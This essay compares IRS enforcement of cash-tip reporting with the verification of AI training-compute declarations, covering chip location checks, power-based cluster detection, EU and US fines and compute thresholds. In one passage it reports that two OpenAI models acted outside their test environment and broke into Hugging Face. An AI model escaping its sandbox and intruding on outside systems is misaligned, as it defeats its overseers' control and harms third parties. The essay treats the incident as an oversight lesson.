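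Sales records show who first bought a chip, but not whether it was later resold or moved. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres for Chinese customers, over suspicions that some of its chips went to China illegally. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents went with Singapore's police to inspect the company.

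### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to make such searches easier. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

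The time a chip takes to answer a signal limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within four thousandths of a second, the message and reply together travelled at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in empty space, so a chip may be much closer than the limit, and a late answer doesn't show that it has moved.

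The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, one of the association's members, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer a request for comment.

Statements from companies are the weakest of the three options because they are also self-reports. The value of inspections depends on their timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the act a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. Rehman has no legal background, but the bill's wording supports the point. That version also gives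 the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. That week, Nvidia also said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US government audits.

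The bill and Nvidia's requirement apply only to chips abroad, but most of the developers that regulators want to check are American and have many of their chips at home. Even abroad, a location check only confirms that a chip is where the register lists it. The chip could still be training a model that nobody has declared.

### Looking for buildings and power

Officials could also search for unreported clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions infrared images, which can reveal a data centre by its heat, and electricity data, which can reveal a large and steady demand for power. The table shows the power the chips alone would need for a 90-day training run on H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Other equipment, especially cooling, would add to that demand.

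| Training compute | H100s needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 2.3 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 23 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 230 megawatts |

Officials could easily find a site that draws 230 megawatts, about the average draw of 190,000 American homes. A site that draws two or three megawatts looks much like an ordinary data centre or a small factory. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations and drew only about 150 kilowatts on average.

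A heat image or an electricity bill also can't show what a data centre is for. Scientists run climate models and simulate molecules on similar equipment, and only much more detailed measurements might distinguish training from this other work. Heat images and electricity bills are best for finding unregistered data centres, which inspectors can then visit.

The electricity company is still a valuable source because it is an independent business that bills for what it measures. It can do for a developer's own chips what the cloud provider does for rented ones. Erben and colleagues suggest that officials use the energy figures in a developer's documentation to calculate training compute themselves. If the building's bills were lower than the energy the developer reported, or far higher, an official would have reason to ask why.

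Satellite monitoring is more hostile, since a government can do it without the owner's consent. Erben and colleagues would keep it as a last resort for high-risk companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud.

### How far Europe can reach

Europe imposes the clearest duty to declare training compute but has few of the places where officials could check the declarations. About 75 percent of data centres and most chip sellers are outside Europe (Erben et al., 2025). The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, so the Commission can ask an American developer for its documents. It has much less power over an American cloud provider, chip maker or electricity company that has no duties under the Act.

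Customer identification and a register of clusters would both have this problem. The 2026 US rules might eventually produce some useful records, but the US government is collecting them to enforce its restrictions on China and has no obligation to share them.

Tax authorities had a similar difficulty with foreign bank accounts. More than a hundred countries now automatically exchange information on these accounts every year. Governments have no such arrangement for computing, and one would be of little use to Europe unless the United States joined, because the largest developers are there.

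### Thousands of tips and a few clusters

In the restaurant with $1,000,000 in sales, customers paid $300,000 in cash. At $100 a bill, that was 3,000 bills, with an average tip of $12. To check every tip, the IRS would have needed someone in the dining room every night, and the United States has hundreds of thousands of restaurants. A training run of 10^26 operations, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of chips, a building to hold them and enough electricity for a town. Only a few companies can afford this, so officials could realistically visit every site.

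The IRS, however, can miss many cash tips without losing much, since each one might be worth only the tax on $12. An AI regulator that overlooks one large cluster may miss the only training run that mattered. Its list of large clusters therefore has to be nearly complete, and the list is short enough to make that possible.

### If smaller clusters are enough

All of this assumes that the models regulators worry about need very large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists more efficient algorithms and training across several sites among the main threats to any compute-based rules. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four. The number of H100s needed for a 90-day run would drop from 32,500 to about 3,600 and then to 400. The rate is only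 an illustration, but Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations suggests that strong models already need less compute than many outsiders had assumed.

Computing is also getting cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and a rate at which each dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing every year. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $4 million in 2026. Many companies could afford that, and a register of the largest clusters would leave most of them out. Lowering the register's size threshold would bring them in, along with universities, banks and weather services, and the register would begin to resemble the IRS's list of restaurants.

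Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds should pick out only the ten or twenty most advanced models, and that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model because of what it can do. This is a good answer for models on the market, which officials can test without knowing where they were trained, but it doesn't work for models that a company keeps for its own use. Evidence of the cluster may be the only sign officials get of those models, and it becomes harder to find as the cluster shrinks.

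Better algorithms help the owners of large clusters too, so they will probably continue to produce the most capable models. Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that the United States, as the leader in such models, would be the first to see what the next generation could do and could then tighten its rules. Officials who watch the largest clusters may therefore learn about a dangerous ability before anyone can reproduce it with a few hundred chips. They will have less time if the compute requirement falls quickly.

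## What does a false declaration cost, and what is a true one worth?

A waiter who leaves $300 in cash tips off the August statement and the tax return saves $22.95 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, at 7.65 percent. If the waiter pays income tax at 12 percent, the omission saves another $36, for a total of $58.95.

### What hidden tips cost

The penalty for not telling the employer is half the Social Security and Medicare taxes due on the missing tips, or $11.48. The waiter can avoid it by showing the IRS a reasonable cause. Carelessness on the tax return can bring an accuracy penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or $7.20 on the $36 of income tax.

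The penalty rate for fraud is 75 percent instead of 20, which would make the penalty $27. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of fraud penalty* (2022) treats the whole underpayment as fraudulent once the IRS establishes that any part of it was, except for what the taxpayer can show was not. But the IRS first has to prove that the waiter meant to evade tax, and a waiter who kept no diary can say he forgot.

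The restaurant risks less. It owes its own 7.65 percent on the missing tips only after the IRS demands it, and never owes the waiter's share. It can often get much of that money back through a credit against income tax, which the Congressional Research Service describes as covering the tax restaurants pay on tips above the amount that brings a worker's pay to $5.15 an hour. The IRS can fine employers a few hundred dollars for each incorrect form, but an employer who copied the waiter's figure in good faith has a strong defence.

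### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose a taxpayer is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them. Call the tax saved T, the chance of detection p, and the penalty r, as a fraction of the tax. A taxpayer who gets caught pays the tax and the penalty, so hiding income is a losing bet when

p × (T + rT) > T, which simplifies to p > 1 / (1 + r)

T cancels out, so the required chance of getting caught is the same for $50 of tax as for $50 million. It is 1/1.2, or 83 percent, with a 20 percent penalty and 57 percent with a 75 percent penalty. For the waiter who faces penalties of $11.48 and $7.20, it is 76 percent.

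Actual audit rates are far below this. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS started about 307,000 audits of individuals, down from 387,000 the year before, according to TIGTA counts reported by the tax blog Taxgirl (2026). It processed almost 162.8 million individual returns, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), so it audited roughly one in 500. Even among people with incomes of $10 million or more, the rate for 2021 returns was only 6.6 percent. At a 0.2 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 500 times the tax.

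The IRS doesn't choose returns at random, so a suspicious one has a higher than one-in-500 chance of being audited. Many people are also honest, or fear audits more than the risk warrants. Still, the gap between 0.2 and 57 percent is far too wide for audits alone to explain why Americans report almost all their wages.

Matching explains much more of it. In 2025, the IRS closed 987,460 cases in which a return disagreed with a third-party report, about twice its 497,621 audits of all kinds, according to its *Compliance presence*. In another 592,773 cases, it used such reports to assess people who had not filed at all. Audits led to more recommended tax, $26.8 billion against $5.9 billion from matching, but most of the audit total came from face-to-face audits. These totals leave out the main benefit of matching, which is that people seldom omit income when they know the IRS has a copy of the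 form.

A tax return that left out the waiter's $600 in card tips would contradict Form W-2, and the IRS would have a good chance of noticing. The $300 in cash isn't on the form, so only an audit could find it, and even an auditor might miss it.

### The deduction for reported tips

The government has also made it cheaper to declare tips honestly. For 2025 to 2028, the tip deduction removes the income tax on up to $25,000 of qualifying tips, though it shrinks gradually for incomes above $150,000, or $300,000 for couples. The tips must appear on a form such as the W-2, or the employee must report them on Form 4137 with the tax return. A waiter who left the $300 off the August statement can still declare it later and claim the deduction.

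Reporting the $300 now costs this waiter $22.95 instead of $58.95. If the IRS found the unreported tips and disallowed the deduction, the waiter would owe $77.63, including both penalties. Hiding the tips would then lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 30 percent, down from 76 percent. That is a large improvement, but 30 percent is still about 150 times the audit rate.

Workers also still save money by hiding tips, because the deduction doesn't cover Social Security and Medicare taxes. Reported tips do count towards Social Security benefits, which may matter to a waiter close to retirement. The deduction doesn't help workers who owe no income tax, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 37 percent of tipped workers earned too little in 2022 to owe any, even before credits.

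By 14 April 2026, over 6 million people had claimed the tip deduction, with an average deduction above $7,100, according to the Treasury Department (2026). The Senate Finance Committee's *A Supercharged Tax Filing Season* (2026) put the number at over 7.5 million in June, with an average above $7,000. Multiplying the June figures gives at least $52 billion in deducted tips.

That is well above the $38 billion on W-2 forms in 2018, but it isn't evidence that workers have become more honest. Prices rose by more than a quarter over the next seven years, and tips rise with the bill. The deduction also covers self-employed people, whose tips were never on a W-2.

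No published evidence yet shows that the deduction has increased reporting. The first year's forms are a poor source because, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), employers faced no penalty for failing to list tips separately for 2025. Workers could calculate the amount in several ways, and some were unsure which tips qualified, according to TaxProf Blog's *Check, Please* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Tip of the Iceberg* papers stop in 2018. Better figures should come from the W-2 forms for 2026, which employers will send out early next year. Researchers could then compare workers who owe income tax with those who don't. If reported tips grew faster only in the first group, the deduction would be a likely cause.

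The deduction is an expensive way to get tips reported honestly. Congress's tax estimators expect it to cost $28.6 billion by 2029, or about $7 billion for each year it applies. If staff at independent restaurants reported all of the $8 billion a year in missing tips in the higher Census estimate, and could deduct it, the government would gain only the Social Security and Medicare taxes, about $1.2 billion a year. Other tipped businesses would add to that, but total missing tips would have to be several times the $8 billion to cover the deduction's cost. Congress also had other reasons for the deduction, including raising tipped workers' take-home pay.

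### Fines for a false compute figure

The EU can fine a developer for the false figure itself. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers who intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, including the duty to notify, or who give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

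Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, fails to publish the required documents or report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state asks for a compute figure, so a developer that wrongly placed itself below 10^26 operations would be liable for neglecting the duties that apply above that threshold.

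Enforcement has barely begun. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine over a compute figure appears to be public. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The unit is small for testing models, but it also has few companies to examine. Officials could question every developer near the threshold each year, though they would have few independent records to check the answers against.

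### What would a developer gain?

A developer that falsely declares training compute below the EU threshold avoids the extra duties, which include cybersecurity requirements, evaluations and incident reports. The saving is hard to estimate. Leading developers already do much of this work, so for them the larger gain might be an earlier release or less attention from officials.

The tax formula needs only a small change. Let B be what the developer saves by avoiding the duties and F the fine. A developer that is caught pays the fine and must still carry out the duties, so cheating loses money on average when p is greater than B / (B + F). The table uses the maximum fines and two invented values of B, in euros for the EU and dollars for the states.

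| Case | Maximum fine | Chance needed if B is 10 million | Chance needed if B is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 1.6 percent | 14 percent |
| EU, turnover of €200 million | €15 million | 40 percent | 87 percent |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 91 percent | 99 percent |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 77 percent | 97 percent |

For a large company, the EU fine can deter cheating even if detection is unlikely. The American fines are too small to do so unless the state finds many violations. Fear for its reputation could still deter the company, because it could lose customers and government contracts in a scandal, and that may well worry it more than a $1 million fine.

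The EU fine may be the weakest deterrent for developers just above the threshold, who are probably the most tempted to make a false declaration. Some may be smaller companies, whose maximum fine could be only €15 million. The Commission would also have to show intent or negligence, which is difficult when its own guidelines accept estimates that are off by 30 percent.

A developer that tells the truth gets no reward comparable to the tip deduction, only the extra duties.

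### When detection comes too late

If the IRS discovers the missing $300 two years later, it can still collect the tax, plus interest and the penalties. It usually has three years to do this, with no time limit for fraud. The government ends up about as well off as if the waiter had paid on time.

When a false declaration about a model is discovered late, the harm can't be undone so easily. Suppose the Commission learns in 2028 that a model released in 2026 was above the threshold. It can fine the developer, order a proper evaluation, and even have the model taken off the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes this last power. These measures work reasonably well if the model runs only on the developer's servers. If the developer published the parameters, officials can't recall the copies other people have. A fine also can't reverse a cyberattack that the model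 helped someone carry out, or remove what later models learned from its output.

In many cases, the late discovery of a false declaration will have done the public little harm because nothing will have gone wrong. Interest can make up for unpaid tax because the loss is certain and its amount is known. It can't make up for leaving a model unexamined, which creates a small chance of a loss that could be very large.

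Speed therefore matters more for compute than for tips. On the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, a run of 10^25 operations takes less than three days, so a cloud provider's twice-yearly report could arrive months after the model was finished. The EU's early-notification rule partly addresses this, but it relies on the developer to come forward.

A model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. Officials can use an accurate compute declaration to identify which developers to watch before something like this happens, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

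Employees may provide the earliest warning. According to 高, the Commission now runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, along with a complaints channel for the public.

### Is compute worth declaring?

Tips are income, so a correct total is exactly what the IRS needs to know, but training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

Defenders of training compute as a measure recommend it as a first filter. Erben and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to verify it without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, which keeps the burden on companies that can afford it. They think other measures do worse on these points, and consider compute the best measure available before release. On this view, officials should use the threshold only to choose which models to examine, and then find out what each model can do by examining it. The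 argument about verification is the weakest, since most of the methods are still untested on frontier training runs.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. For example, the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, a year after its release. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Hooker also noted that a model can perform better if it does more computing each time someone uses it, and training totals don't include that computing. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

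Later evidence mostly supports her. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as many operations to train as Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, yet only Llama is above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, partly because newer models use more compute to reason before they answer. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that California's threshold has the same problem as the EU's.

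Hooker's criticism is much more damaging if lawmakers want the threshold to catch every model above a certain level of ability. They then have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve, and it will eventually cover a great many companies. If they want to catch only the ten or twenty most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, they may have to raise it as the leading companies spend more. Even then, officials need a way to add a capable model that used little compute. The AI Act gives the Commission that power, but SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone.

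The weak link between compute and ability also affects how much a false figure matters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how a language model's prediction error falls as compute grows. By their formula, a well-designed model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has only about 3 percent less avoidable error (the part that a larger model and more data could remove) than one trained with 9 × 10^24. A developer that uses the higher amount and declares the lower one escapes the EU's extra duties but conceals almost nothing about what its model can do. If it had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the avoidable error would be about 30 percent lower, and the same declaration would conceal a far more capable model. Officials with limited time should look first for large understatements, which their records are also more likely to expose.
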